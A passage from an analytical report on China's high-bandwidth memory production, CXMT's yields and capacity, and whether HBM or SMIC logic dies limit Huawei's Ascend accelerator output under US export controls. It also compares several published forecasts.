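| HBM3-level performance in volume production | SK Hynix, June 2022 | November 2026 | 4 years 5 months |
| HBM3E in volume production | SK Hynix, early 2024 | November 2026 | About 2¾ years |
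| HBM3E in volume production | Samsung, by late 2024 | November 2026 | About 2 years |

The two-year estimate is therefore about right if we compare CXMT with Samsung and accept the name CXMT gives its product. The second row is more relevant to an accelerator designer who cares about speed, at least until CXMT improves the chip.

The November date is also uncertain. Downing still found no Chinese HBM in volume on November 25, so Morgan Stanley may be using "volume production" to mean the limited output that Reuters's sources had expected. Tom's Hardware thought mass production could start in 2027. If it starts in the middle of that year, the lag behind SK Hynix will be more than three years.

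The fall from eight years to less than three overstates how quickly CXMT has caught up, because the first figure exaggerates how far behind it was. CXMT didn't make any DRAM until 2019, and it had little reason to make HBM while it could sell ordinary memory and Chinese chip designers could buy HBM from Samsung. CXMT has also apparently skipped volume production of HBM3, which shortens the measured lag but leaves it without the experience of making HBM3 in volume.

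Qualification, the process by which a customer approves memory for use in its products, could add to the delay, as it did for Samsung with Nvidia. CXMT's customers will probably be less demanding because they can't lawfully buy standalone HBM stacks from a better supplier. Even so, Neil Shah of Counterpoint, quoted by The Investor, called CXMT's HBM "unproven at scale".

### What the yield figures mean

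EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (December 7, 2026) gives CXMT's current yield as 20% to 30% and SK Hynix's as roughly 70%, without naming a source for either figure. Both match what two unnamed people told Reuters in October, so they are probably almost six weeks old and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

The Reuters figure could refer to dies or finished stacks, but two bank reports from early December help narrow this down. Morgan Stanley put CXMT's yield at about 40%, while Nomura, two days earlier, estimated about 25% after final testing, according to 林.

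Both banks could be right if Morgan Stanley counted dies and Nomura counted finished stacks. If 40% of dies work and 70% of stacks survive assembly, as Wang and colleagues assumed for CXMT's HBM3, the overall yield is 28%. That is close to Nomura's figure and within the range Reuters reported, so the 20% to 30% is most likely the overall yield. This is an inference, because it isn't clear from the summaries of Morgan Stanley's report which yield the bank measured. The bank could also have been describing the revised chip, which CXMT designed to improve yield.

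If SK Hynix's 70% is also an overall yield, the company gets 2.3 to 3.5 times as many working stacks as CXMT from the same number of dies, for stacks of the same height. Neither SK Hynix nor Samsung publishes its HBM3E yield (장, 2026, *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*), so SK Hynix's figure is also an outside estimate.

New products usually start with poor yields. 快科技 cites earlier reports that Samsung and SK Hynix managed only 10% to 20% when they started making HBM3E in 2024, and Morgan Stanley thinks they started below 40%. Such low yields are more plausible for Samsung, which was struggling to meet Nvidia's requirements, than for SK Hynix, which had already sold nearly all its HBM for the following year. If the reports are right, CXMT has made a respectable start.

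CXMT is aiming for a yield of 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027, according to Morgan Stanley. If the bank's 40% is a die yield, the target probably is too, and the yield of finished stacks would be lower. By then Samsung should be well into HBM4E. Its chief technology officer told staff in June 2026 that HBM4E's yield had passed 70% in reliability tests, 许 reported. The industry usually treats 80% as mature. Yields in mass production may differ from those in reliability tests, so the 70% figure doesn't show that Samsung can already make HBM4E as efficiently as HBM3E.

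### Wafers, stacks and bandwidth

Even if CXMT matched its rivals' current product, it could still make far less of it. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT had 1% of the world's HBM wafer supply in 2025 and will have 12% in 2028. They forecast 100,000 HBM wafers a month for CXMT at the end of 2028. At a 12% share, that implies about 830,000 a month worldwide, with about 730,000 coming from other companies.

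The table extends this to stacks and bandwidth. It assumes that all dies are the same size, that CXMT makes 8-high HBM3E with an overall yield of 50%, and that the others make 12-high HBM4E with a yield of 70%. For HBM4E it uses 16 Gb/s per pin, the top speed the Korean companies have announced, which gives 4,096 GB/s per stack.

| Measure, end of 2028 | Other companies' output ÷ CXMT's | Calculation |
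|---|---|---|
| HBM wafers | 7.3 | 733,000 ÷ 100,000 |
| Dies in working stacks | 10 | 7.3 × 70 ÷ 50 |
| Working stacks | 6.8 | 10.3 × 8 ÷ 12 |
| Total bandwidth | 24 | 6.8 × 4,096 ÷ 1,178 |

Counting stacks overstates CXMT's position, because an 8-high stack uses fewer dies and holds less memory than taller stacks. CXMT is much further behind when measured by total bandwidth. The bandwidth ratio of 24 is probably too high, since other companies will still be selling some older HBM in 2028. If their average stack only met the HBM4 standard of 2,048 GB/s, the ratio would be about 12.

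Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei could get from Chinese makers, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. The gap in the total memory bandwidth of the chips each company ships shrinks much less, from 71 times to 32 times. By 2028 China will be making far more HBM, but Nvidia will be using faster memory.

A company can close a generation gap with one product that works well enough to sell, which might take a few thousand good stacks, but it needs factories to close a volume gap. Better yields alone wouldn't close CXMT's volume gap, because it starts from about a hundredth of the world's HBM wafers, and going from a 25% yield to 100% would only quadruple its output.

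Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to add about 85,000 wafers a month of total DRAM capacity in 2026, more than SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. In 2028 they expect all three rivals to add more than CXMT, with CXMT adding 80,000, SK Hynix 90,000, Samsung 110,000 and Micron 115,000.

Packaging could limit output in the short term. CXMT's 17.1 billion yuan HBM packaging plant in Shanghai has slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year, 장 reported. Morgan Stanley expects China to make enough HBM3E for about 800,000 accelerators in 2027, less than a fifth of the AI chips China will ship. Even at eight stacks per accelerator, that would be 6.4 million stacks, about half of what Chinese companies stockpiled in 2024.

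### What the leaders will ship in 2027 and 2028

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron will probably earn a growing share of their HBM revenue from HBM4 and HBM4E. Nvidia's Rubin accelerators use HBM4, and 许 reports that HBM4E is meant for Rubin Ultra in 2027. The shift to HBM4E could take longer, because Epoch AI mentions reports that the denser Rubin Ultra systems have slipped to 2028.

The leading HBM makers also have manufacturing problems. Wang and colleagues write that 12-high HBM4 still suffers from cracked dies, heat and lost yield. They expect Nvidia to use 12-high HBM4E in Rubin Ultra, partly because 16-high stacks would need more wafers and waste more of them. Epoch AI says Nvidia is lowering the memory specifications of its 2027 flagship because memory is scarce and expensive. These problems give CXMT some time to catch up, though it will face most of them too when it moves to taller stacks.

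Huawei's roadmap suggests that Chinese HBM won't catch up in speed by 2028. Epoch AI infers from the Ascend 970's planned bandwidth of 14.4 TB/s that Huawei expects its suppliers to offer something between HBM3E and HBM4 by then. If the chip has eight stacks, each would need to deliver 1,800 GB/s. Samsung's HBM4 delivered about 3,000 GB/s per stack in February 2026, so Chinese memory would still be almost three years behind.

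### Where the lack of EUV begins to matter

The lack of EUV lithography probably won't stop CXMT from making HBM3E, but Wang and colleagues expect lower yields, especially for HBM dies, because G5 is harder to make without EUV. ChinaTalk thought CXMT could probably get as far as the 1β node.

Samsung plans to use its 1d process, two generations after 1β, for HBM5. CXMT would find its lack of EUV hardest to work around at that node. It could still build a stack with a fast interface from older DRAM cells, but each die would hold less memory for its size and probably use more power. CXMT's 4F² cell might reduce this disadvantage if the company can make it in volume.

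The base die could become a problem sooner. DIGITIMES reports that CXMT has passed its base die technology to contract manufacturers, including Nexchip, which is backed by Hefei's government. A Chinese base die close to Samsung's 4-nanometre one would have to be made on SMIC's most advanced lines. Those lines also lack EUV, and Huawei needs them for its logic dies. CXMT could use an older process, but its HBM4 would probably be slower or run hotter.

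### Which lag matters to Huawei

Huawei doesn't need the world's best HBM for its next few accelerators, so the lack of a Chinese HBM4 matters less to it than the gap between the speed of CXMT's HBM3E and the speed the Ascend 950DT needs.

Huawei can also make up for some of the speed gap through design. Wang and colleagues expect it to work with CXMT on custom HBM that doesn't follow JEDEC's standards, and think this could close the bandwidth gap. 快科技 expects CXMT to sell standard HBM3E to other customers while Huawei pursues its own, riskier designs. Companies such as Cambricon and T-Head would then depend more than Huawei on how good CXMT's standard product is.

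A custom interface would not give Huawei more wafers, and a more difficult design could lower the yield. Huawei will also have to compete with other Chinese chip designers for CXMT's output. It could probably accept memory a generation old if it could buy enough, so the lag in output is likely to matter to Huawei for longer than the lag in speed.

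## Whether HBM limits Huawei's Ascend output

HBM limits how many Ascend 950DTs and 910Cs Huawei can make, but not how many 950PRs, which probably make up about half of its output in 2026. Published forecasts for the year range from about 250,000 Ascends to "a few million", partly because some forecasters count only chips with Chinese HBM.

An input is the binding constraint if more of it would raise output while more of the others would not. Suppose Huawei has enough logic dies for 1 million accelerators, packaging capacity for 600,000 and HBM for 400,000. It can make 400,000. If its HBM supply doubled, output would rise only to 600,000, because packaging would become the limit. So even if HBM is the binding constraint today, we can't tell from that alone how much more Huawei could make with unlimited HBM.

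### From memory wafers to accelerators

If accelerators are finished five months after their memory wafers are started, as Epoch AI assumes, chips finished in 2026 use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026, when CXMT had little HBM capacity. The table shows the remaining steps of the calculation for the 96 GB version of the 950DT, using SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's HBM capacity (5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 30,000 at the end of 2026) and the die count and yield from the earlier HBM3 comparison.

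| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HBM wafers started in the 12 months | Steady growth from zero at the end of 2024 | 106,000 |
| Dies | 584 per wafer | 62 million |
| Working stacks | 8 dies each, 25% overall yield | 1.9 million |
| Stacks for Huawei | 75% of CXMT's output, plus XMC's, which is a tenth of CXMT's | 1.6 million |
| 950DTs started | 4 stacks each | 410,000 |
| Working 950DTs | 80% packaging yield | 330,000 |

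Epoch AI's own model gives 240,000, which is reasonably close given how uncertain the inputs are. The calculation here is probably a little high, because it assumes that CXMT can make the 24-gigabit dies the 950DT needs in the same area as 16-gigabit ones.

The timing of CXMT's expansion matters more than the HBM yield. Huawei would get about 260,000 chips if the yield were 20% instead of 25%, but fewer than 200,000 if the whole expansion ran three months late.

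### Three forecasts for 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends that year and far fewer in 2026. They expected SMIC to have more than enough capacity for Huawei's logic dies, with 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026. They thought Huawei would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of dies. But they expected CXMT to make only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. They thought Huawei could make more than 5 million if it had unlimited HBM.

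The estimate that 2 million HBM stacks are enough for 250,000 packages, at eight stacks each, assumes no packaging losses. At an 80% yield, only 200,000 of those packages would work.

Grunewald and Akula were more optimistic about Chinese memory. In February 2026 they estimated that China would make about 7 million HBM "dies" that year, enough for about 600,000 accelerators. They must have meant stacks, because they assumed eight stacks per accelerator and a 70% packaging yield, and 7 million ÷ 8 × 0.7 is about 610,000. Seven million dies would make only 875,000 8-high stacks, enough for about 77,000 accelerators at the same yield.

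To make seven million stacks in 2026, at about 18 per wafer, CXMT would need to start 32,000 HBM wafers every month. That is slightly more than SemiAnalysis expected it to be capable of by December, so the seven-million estimate may treat capacity planned for the end of the year as if it were available throughout.

Epoch AI made its estimate later in 2026. The table compares the three forecasts of Chinese HBM, assuming 16 GB per stack for the earlier two and 24 GB for Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's stack count is calculated from its estimate of 240,000 chips, assuming an 80% packaging yield and adding the stacks that CXMT sells to other companies.

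| Forecast | Chinese stacks in 2026 (million) | Memory (million GB) | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2 | 32 | 250,000 to 300,000 |
| Grunewald and Akula | 7 | 112 | About 600,000 |
| Epoch AI | 1.6 | 37 | 240,000, for Huawei alone |

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI nearly agree on how much HBM China would make, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, five times the top of SemiAnalysis's range.

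### What the SemiAnalysis forecast missed

Most of the difference comes from memory that Patel and colleagues left out. The next table breaks down Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million chips by memory source.

| Chips | Memory | How SemiAnalysis treated it |
|---|---|---|
| 240,000 950DTs | Chinese HBM | Included, as 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs |
| 280,000 910Cs | HBM left from the 2024 stockpile | Expected it to run out by the end of 2025 |
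| 150,000 910Cs | Stockpiled HBM that smuggling in 2025 saved | Assumed no smuggling |
| 80,000 950DTs | HBM smuggled in 2026 | Assumed no smuggling |
| 750,000 950PRs | Slower memory, probably not HBM | Thought it unsuitable |

The 950PR, which uses slower memory for prefill, accounts for by far the largest part of the gap. Patel and colleagues, who published ten days before Huawei announced the chip, had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models.

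Their central claim about HBM holds up better. They predicted that China would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025, which looks wrong for Ascends overall but roughly right for those with HBM. The comparison below assumes that every 2025 Ascend other than the 910C was a 910B with four HBM stacks.

| Measure | 2025, SemiAnalysis | 2026, Epoch AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Ascends | 805,000 | 1,500,000 | +86% |
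| Ascends with HBM | 805,000 | 750,000 | −7% |
| HBM stacks in working chips (million) | 5.8 | 4.7 | −19% |
| HBM in working chips (million GB) | 93 | 86 | −8% |

Huawei would thus nearly double its output while using less HBM.

Epoch AI's total also needs some caution. It matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, but the two figures aren't fully independent. Half of Epoch AI's total comes from a reported Huawei plan to ship 750,000 950PRs.

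The figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now looks too high. CXMT apparently began volume production of HBM3E only in November, and even that date is disputed. Memory from wafers started that month would reach finished accelerators in about April 2027. Unless Huawei has another large Chinese supplier, it will probably have made far fewer than 240,000 of these chips by the end of December. If it made none, its total output would be about 1.26 million chips, of which only 510,000 would have HBM. The delay strengthens the case that HBM is what limits 950DT output.

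### Beijing's request and the price rises

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted looser HBM controls as part of a trade deal (Free Malaysia Today, *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal*, 2025). According to UNN's *China wants the US to ease export controls on chips*, Vice Premier He Lifeng's team had also raised HBM in some of its talks with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

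Patel and colleagues see this as evidence that Beijing also considers HBM the bottleneck, since it didn't ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography tools. The inference is reasonable, but negotiators also ask for what they think they can get. Washington was very unlikely to give Huawei access to TSMC again, and HBM might have seemed a smaller concession, though not to everyone in Washington. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) quoted one critic who called looser controls "a gift to Huawei and SMIC".

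Prices are more direct evidence of a shortage. In September 2026, Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) reported large increases, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter:

| Product | Earlier price (yuan) | September 2026 price (yuan) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT | About 167,000 to 208,000, two months before | Above 250,000 | 20% to 50% |
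| Ascend 950PR | About 60,000, start of the year | Above 80,000 | About 30% |
| Ascend 910C | About 90,000, start of the year | Above 110,000 | About 22% |

The earlier 950DT prices are calculated from the reported increase. Cambricon raised the indicated price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and two smaller companies, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX, raised theirs by similar amounts. The sources blamed the cost of HBM, which they said Chinese companies increasingly bought on the grey market at several times the price paid elsewhere.

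The size of the 950DT's price increase, roughly $6,200 to $12,400 per card or $1,600 to $3,100 for each of its four stacks, fits that explanation. The price of a smuggled HBM3E stack rose by somewhat more over the year to November, to about $4,000. The card's new price of about $37,000 also makes smuggled memory easier to afford. Four smuggled stacks would take up 43% of it, compared with 80% of the $20,000 that Epoch AI had assumed.

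The other two increases are harder to attribute to the cost of HBM. Huawei probably bought most of the 910C's memory in 2024, so its costs for that chip may not have risen much. The 950PR probably has no HBM. At Counterpoint's average DRAM price for the third quarter, about $15 per GB, all of its 128 GB would cost about $1,900, which is less than the chip's price increase of about $3,000, though a custom memory design could cost more than average. Buyers were probably bidding up every kind of accelerator because there weren't enough of them. A shortage of either HBM or logic dies would have that effect.

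### The case that SMIC is the real limit

The best argument that logic dies are the constraint is that SMIC has never had to supply Huawei on its own. Huawei got more than 2.9 million Ascend logic dies from TSMC in breach of US controls, according to Patel and colleagues. The 910B uses one die and the 910C uses two. If all the chips shipped in 2024 were 910Bs, their shipment figures imply that Huawei needed about 2 million dies for the Ascends it shipped in 2024 and 2025, or 2.5 million allowing for packaging losses of 20%. TSMC's dies could have covered all of these, so Huawei's past output is weak evidence of how many dies SMIC can make.

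McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, also thinks SMIC may be struggling to make good dies in quantity. He notes that the Ascend 950 has less computing power than the 910C, which is unusual for a newer chip. Epoch AI thinks yield is probably why Huawei replaced the 910C's two dies of about 665 square millimetres with two of about 400.

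But Huawei also halved the number of HBM stacks. The 910C has about 166 square millimetres of logic per stack and the 950DT about 200, so Huawei economised on memory at least as much as on logic, and a smaller chip makes sense if either is scarce.

Official US estimates of Huawei's Ascend output are too inconsistent to show whether HBM limits it. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascends that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). TrendForce pointed out that the Wall Street Journal had reported that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000. Six months after Kessler's testimony, White House officials deciding whether to approve H200 sales reportedly used an estimate of "a few million" 910Cs for 2026. The House Select Committee on China (2025) challenged that figure in a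 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, doubting that China could make the 910C at scale without TSMC.

The low official estimate supported its users' view that export controls were working, and the high one helped its users justify selling Nvidia's chips to compete with Huawei. Kessler's figure could still be compatible with the higher shipments. He was describing "production capacity", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, and may have left out chips with dies from TSMC. If so, he thought SMIC severely limited output in 2025.

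The committee's letter also cites a report that Beijing was rationing SMIC's capacity to favour Huawei. Rationing shows that advanced logic is scarce in China as a whole, but because Huawei gets priority, the shortage is less likely to limit its output than that of Cambricon and other designers.

A rough calculation suggests that SMIC can make enough logic dies for Huawei's current output. Epoch AI's figure of 1.07 million Ascend 950s implies about 2.7 million good dies, allowing for packaging losses. About 143 dies of 400 square millimetres fit on a wafer. If 30% of them worked, Huawei would need about 5,200 wafers a month, less than 10% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have in 2026. At a 10% yield, it would need about 15,600. The capacity figure is an outside estimate, and not all of SMIC's advanced lines can run the process that the 950 uses. Even so, SMIC would have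 to be doing far worse than forecast for a shortage of logic dies to prevent this level of output.

The supply of logic dies would limit Huawei's output well before it reached 5 million 910Cs. With 20,000 SMIC wafers a month, Huawei would need a yield of about 65% on its large 910C dies to make that many. At a 30% yield, it could make about 2.3 million. More HBM would therefore have helped Huawei a lot, but perhaps less than half as much as SemiAnalysis suggested.

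### Packaging and software

Packaging losses waste HBM, so better packaging has the same effect as more memory. If Huawei's packaging yield rose from the 70% that Grunewald and Akula assume to the 80% that Epoch AI assumes, it would get 14% more accelerators from the same stacks. But if Huawei had too few packaging lines, extra HBM would not help. Epoch AI acknowledges that packaging or logic could be the limit first, in which case its forecasts based on Chinese HBM would be upper bounds.

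Epoch AI's stockpile estimate gives some reason to suspect that something other than HBM limited Huawei's output in 2025. It implies that Huawei started 2026 with enough HBM for 430,000 more 910Cs. Patel and colleagues thought a lack of HBM had cut Huawei's 2025 output from a possible 1,175,000 Ascends to 805,000, but Huawei could have made up that loss of 370,000 with the memory Epoch AI thinks it still had.

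Both accounts could be partly right if Huawei was saving memory for 2026 or had a lot of it in unfinished packages. At the 2025 rate, three months of 910C production would use about 1.6 million stacks, more than a third of the 4.3 million left over. But if Epoch AI is right about the leftover stacks, HBM was probably not the only limit on Huawei in 2025.

Software affects how useful Ascends are, but it would limit output only if it kept Huawei from selling them. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek failed to complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascends, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C performs 60% as well as Nvidia's H100.

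*Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that the 910C had sold out there by August 2026. According to Huxiu's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026), Eric Xu said that Huawei was supplying as many chips as it could make and that future sales would depend on supply. He expected the global shortage of AI chips to last until about 2029, and longer in China, but did not say which component was in short supply. Liao Heng, chief scientist at Huawei's chip-design arm, added that new programming languages were narrowing Nvidia's software advantage. Huawei has an interest in saying that its products are in demand, but rising prices support Xu's account.

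### Why the answer differs for the 950PR and the 950DT

The 950PR and 950DT use the same logic dies, so the mix of the two is good evidence of what Huawei lacks. Huawei could have used the pair of logic dies in each 950PR to make a 950DT, which sells for about three times as much, if it had four suitable HBM stacks. If Huawei really is making more than twice as many 950PRs as 950DTs, it is very likely short of HBM for the 950DT rather than logic dies.

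Cost and demand could explain part of the mix, because some customers want a cheaper chip for prefill. The release dates also matter, because the 950PR had most of a year's head start. But Huawei designed the 950DT for both training and decode, and customers short of computing power would surely buy more 950DTs if more were available.

More HBM might change which Ascend chips Huawei makes without increasing the total. If Huawei is already using all its Ascend 950 logic dies, four extra stacks would let it make a 950DT instead of a 950PR. That chip's memory bandwidth would be 4 TB/s instead of 1.6, but its peak computing speed and the number of chips would stay the same. If Huawei has spare logic dies, the same four stacks would let it make an additional accelerator. Much of the effect of an HBM shortage may therefore not show up in total unit counts.

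The limit on 950PR output is less clear. CXMT makes far more phone memory than HBM, so Huawei could probably get enough memory for many more than 750,000 chips if it outbid phone makers. Logic dies, ordinary packaging or Huawei's production plan is a more likely limit than memory. Huawei can substitute slower memory only to a limited extent, because customers still need faster chips for decode.

Huawei plans to keep making both PR and DT chips. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that a 960PR will follow the 960DT in the third quarter of 2027. The 960DT has 288 GB of memory, three times the 950DT's 96 GB, so the same supply of HBM will be enough for only a third as many chips. Huawei could therefore use much more HBM in 2027 without making more accelerators, which may be why it reportedly plans to rely on Korean memory for the 960DT.

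### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Epoch AI compares the two companies by converting their chips into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak arithmetic speed. Huawei's 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips, and each is nearly seven times as fast on average, so Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

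Other estimates are similar. McGuire estimated that Huawei would have under 3% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 if it made 1 million chips, and about 4% if it made 2 million. In Senate testimony in June 2026, Feith (2026) cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would make 1% to 2% as much computing power as the United States. This percentage should be lower than McGuire's because it compares Huawei with all US production, not just Nvidia's.

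These percentages compare arithmetic performance, so they count the 950PR in full. At half an H100 each, the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs contribute about 43% of Huawei's total. The 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM contribute 14%, equivalent to about 120,000 H100s. If Huawei had only those 950DTs, Nvidia's total would be nearly 200 times as large as Huawei's.

Epoch AI splits that gap into how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power it gets from each gigabyte.

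| Nvidia's lead over Huawei, using only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per GB of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The total is the product of the two rows above it. If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia in 2026, Nvidia's lead would fall from about 200 times to 2.7 times. In 2028, the same change would still leave Nvidia 9 times ahead. By then, Chinese memory makers will have expanded, while Nvidia will have moved to much faster logic dies that SMIC can't match.

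The 2028 figures depend heavily on the specifications of Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, which aren't settled. Epoch AI assumes 256 GB of memory per chip, but Nvidia is reportedly considering as little as 192 GB. If Nvidia sold only the 192 GB version, at the same computing speed, its lead in computing speed per gigabyte would rise from 9 times to about 12 times.

Epoch AI describes this as a shift in Huawei's constraint from HBM to chip performance. That is true of the gap with Nvidia, but Epoch AI's model assumes that HBM remains the binding constraint on the number of Ascends Huawei can make through 2028. Huawei could still need more memory to make more chips, even though those chips would do less and less to close the gap.

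Huawei could also pair more logic with each gigabyte of HBM, as Nvidia may do with Rubin Ultra. This would get more computing power out of scarce memory, but Huawei would need far more logic dies from SMIC, and their supply could then limit Ascend output.

Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers, and calculates that Huawei would produce the equivalent of about 11 million H100s, or 11% of Nvidia's output. It calls smuggling on that scale implausible. Even with that much memory, Huawei would run out of logic dies long before using it all, unless SMIC expanded much faster or greatly improved its yield. An Ascend 960 should be about as fast as an H100. If Huawei needs four 400-square-millimetre dies for each one, 11 million of them would take about 107,000 SMIC wafers a month at a 30% yield. Patel and colleagues expected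 SMIC to have only 80,000 a month in 2027 for all its advanced chips.

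## Whether the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency

The HBM ban has very probably made Chinese companies work harder on HBM. There is little evidence that it helped them succeed sooner, and it has almost certainly left China with less AI computing power in 2026 than it would otherwise have had. People who argue over whether the controls "backfire" often treat these three effects as one.

### The argument that controls backfire

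According to CSIS, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, warned in 2023 that the United States risked "spurring the development of an ecosystem that's led by competitors". Nvidia has sales to lose, but some independent researchers agree. In CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue that the controls may achieve what decades of Chinese industrial policy could not. Beijing had put an estimated $150 billion of public money into chips, but Chinese buyers preferred foreign parts because they were better. Once the buyers feared losing their foreign suppliers, they had their own reasons to help domestic ones improve.

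This argument fits HBM well. Wang and colleagues think Chinese accelerator companies would still choose foreign HBM3 or HBM3E if they could get it. By the earlier estimate, CXMT has to charge about $1,400 for a 16 GB stack to earn as much per wafer as it does from DDR5. At an assumed contract price of $30 per GB, a Korean stack of that size would cost $480. CXMT could hardly compete with that price, but it can compete with smuggled stacks at $4,000. The ban therefore gives CXMT customers while its product is still poor, and CXMT can use their orders to improve its yield.

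The controls also give Huawei a reason to support suppliers it might otherwise ignore. Reuters' *Huawei-led Chinese firms aim to make advanced memory chips by 2026* (2024) relays a report that Huawei was leading a state-backed group of companies, including Fujian Jinhua, that had built at least two competing HBM production lines using memory dies from different companies. Huawei would probably be the largest buyer. But the project began in 2023, so it can only be a response to earlier controls, such as Huawei's 2019 Entity List designation, or to the expectation of new ones.

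The best evidence of a wider effect comes from toolmakers. Chinese companies had 10% to 15% of China's equipment market before the controls, according to Shivakumar and colleagues, and their share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Stockpiling could explain part of that last rise, because chipmakers that had bought foreign tools early would later buy fewer. But foreign sales would have had to fall by 38% to explain all of it, and many American toolmakers reported that their sales in China were still growing. Some of the shift is probably real, though Shivakumar and colleagues think it mostly involves equipment for older chips.

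### The argument that controls mostly add cost and delay

In CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen argues that China wanted self-sufficiency in semiconductors long before the US controls. A 2006 science plan called for it, and a 2015 roadmap set targets for replacing foreign equipment, including Chinese immersion scanners by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. Allen accepts that the controls increased China's desire for its own tools, but they also took away foreign parts, training and advice that had helped Chinese companies improve.

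Allen points out that China came to dominate solar cells and did very well in electric cars without US export controls to spur it on. He also argues that if the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, China would buy and copy them but keep building its own, because it could not count on the sales continuing. If he is right, selling China more HBM would not persuade it to stop developing its own.

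The comparison with solar cells shows that controls aren't necessary for rapid progress, but not that they have no effect. Allen's own account of YMTC suggests that they do have one. In 2019, before any significant US controls applied to YMTC, the company and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people full-time to replacing American technology because they feared being cut off.

On this second view, CXMT has made progress because the equipment controls had gaps. Applied Materials and Lam Research had licences to supply it from mid-2023, according to Nikkei Asia's *China's CXMT aims to build country's first advanced memory chips for AI*. A DIGITIMES report cited by CSIS put CXMT's capacity at 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 and 200,000 in 2024. Allen saw little point in banning HBM exports to China while selling it the tools to make HBM.

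The controls are also inconsistent on XMC. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* places it among the companies leading China's effort to replace foreign technology. In December 2024 BIS gave XMC the strict Footnote 5 designation on the Entity List, but also made it eligible for the exception for older equipment. CSIS warned that XMC could buy tools supposedly for older chips and later use them for HBM.

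### Chinese HBM projects before and after the ban

Most of China's main HBM projects date from before 2025, which suggests that the ban did not start the effort. The table combines press reports with events covered earlier.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2022 to May 2024 | Patent offices publish 129 CXMT filings related to HBM |
| 2023 | CXMT makes die stacking a priority, and Huawei's group starts work |
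| Early 2024 | CXMT has received some HBM tools from American and Japanese suppliers, and XMC is due to start building a plant for 3,000 HBM wafers a month |
| May 2024 | CXMT and Tongfu are showing HBM samples to customers, and China sets up the third phase of its national chip fund |
| August 2024 | CXMT is reportedly mass-producing HBM2 |
| December 2024 | The United States restricts HBM sales |
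| October 2025 | CXMT has reportedly delivered HBM3 samples to Huawei |
| March 2026 | Naura unveils a hybrid bonder |
| By August 2026 | The chip fund has invested 450 million yuan in a company that makes HBM bonding tools |
| August 2026 | CXMT is reportedly making HBM3E in small quantities |

The patent figures come from a Reuters report carried by GDN Online. Patent offices published 14 of the applications in 2022, 46 in 2023 and 69 in the first months of 2024. They normally publish an application about 18 months after receiving it, so CXMT had probably filed nearly all of the applications by the end of 2022, two years before the ban.

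Before the ban, an industry insider quoted in Yicai Global's *China's Third Big Fund to Have Wider Investment Scope, Insiders Say* already expected the new state fund to give priority to memory such as HBM. The fund's later investment in bonding tools, reported in TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026), is worth about $67 million, less than 1% of what CXMT raised from its share listing. Naura has adapted its etching, deposition and cleaning tools for HBM, though Tom's Hardware says it is unclear whether CXMT uses them in mass production.

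The ban therefore did not start China's HBM effort, but these dates could understate its influence because Chinese companies expected it and acted early. An industry executive told Nikkei Asia that CXMT wanted to secure HBM equipment that was not yet under export controls, even though its HBM technology wasn't ready for mass production. CSIS writes that CXMT began buying these tools in February 2024, shortly after American commentators suggested restricting them. The threat of a control can speed up purchases, so December 2024 is a poor dividing line. Earlier controls may also explain some of the effort.

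### The AI boom and the memory shortage

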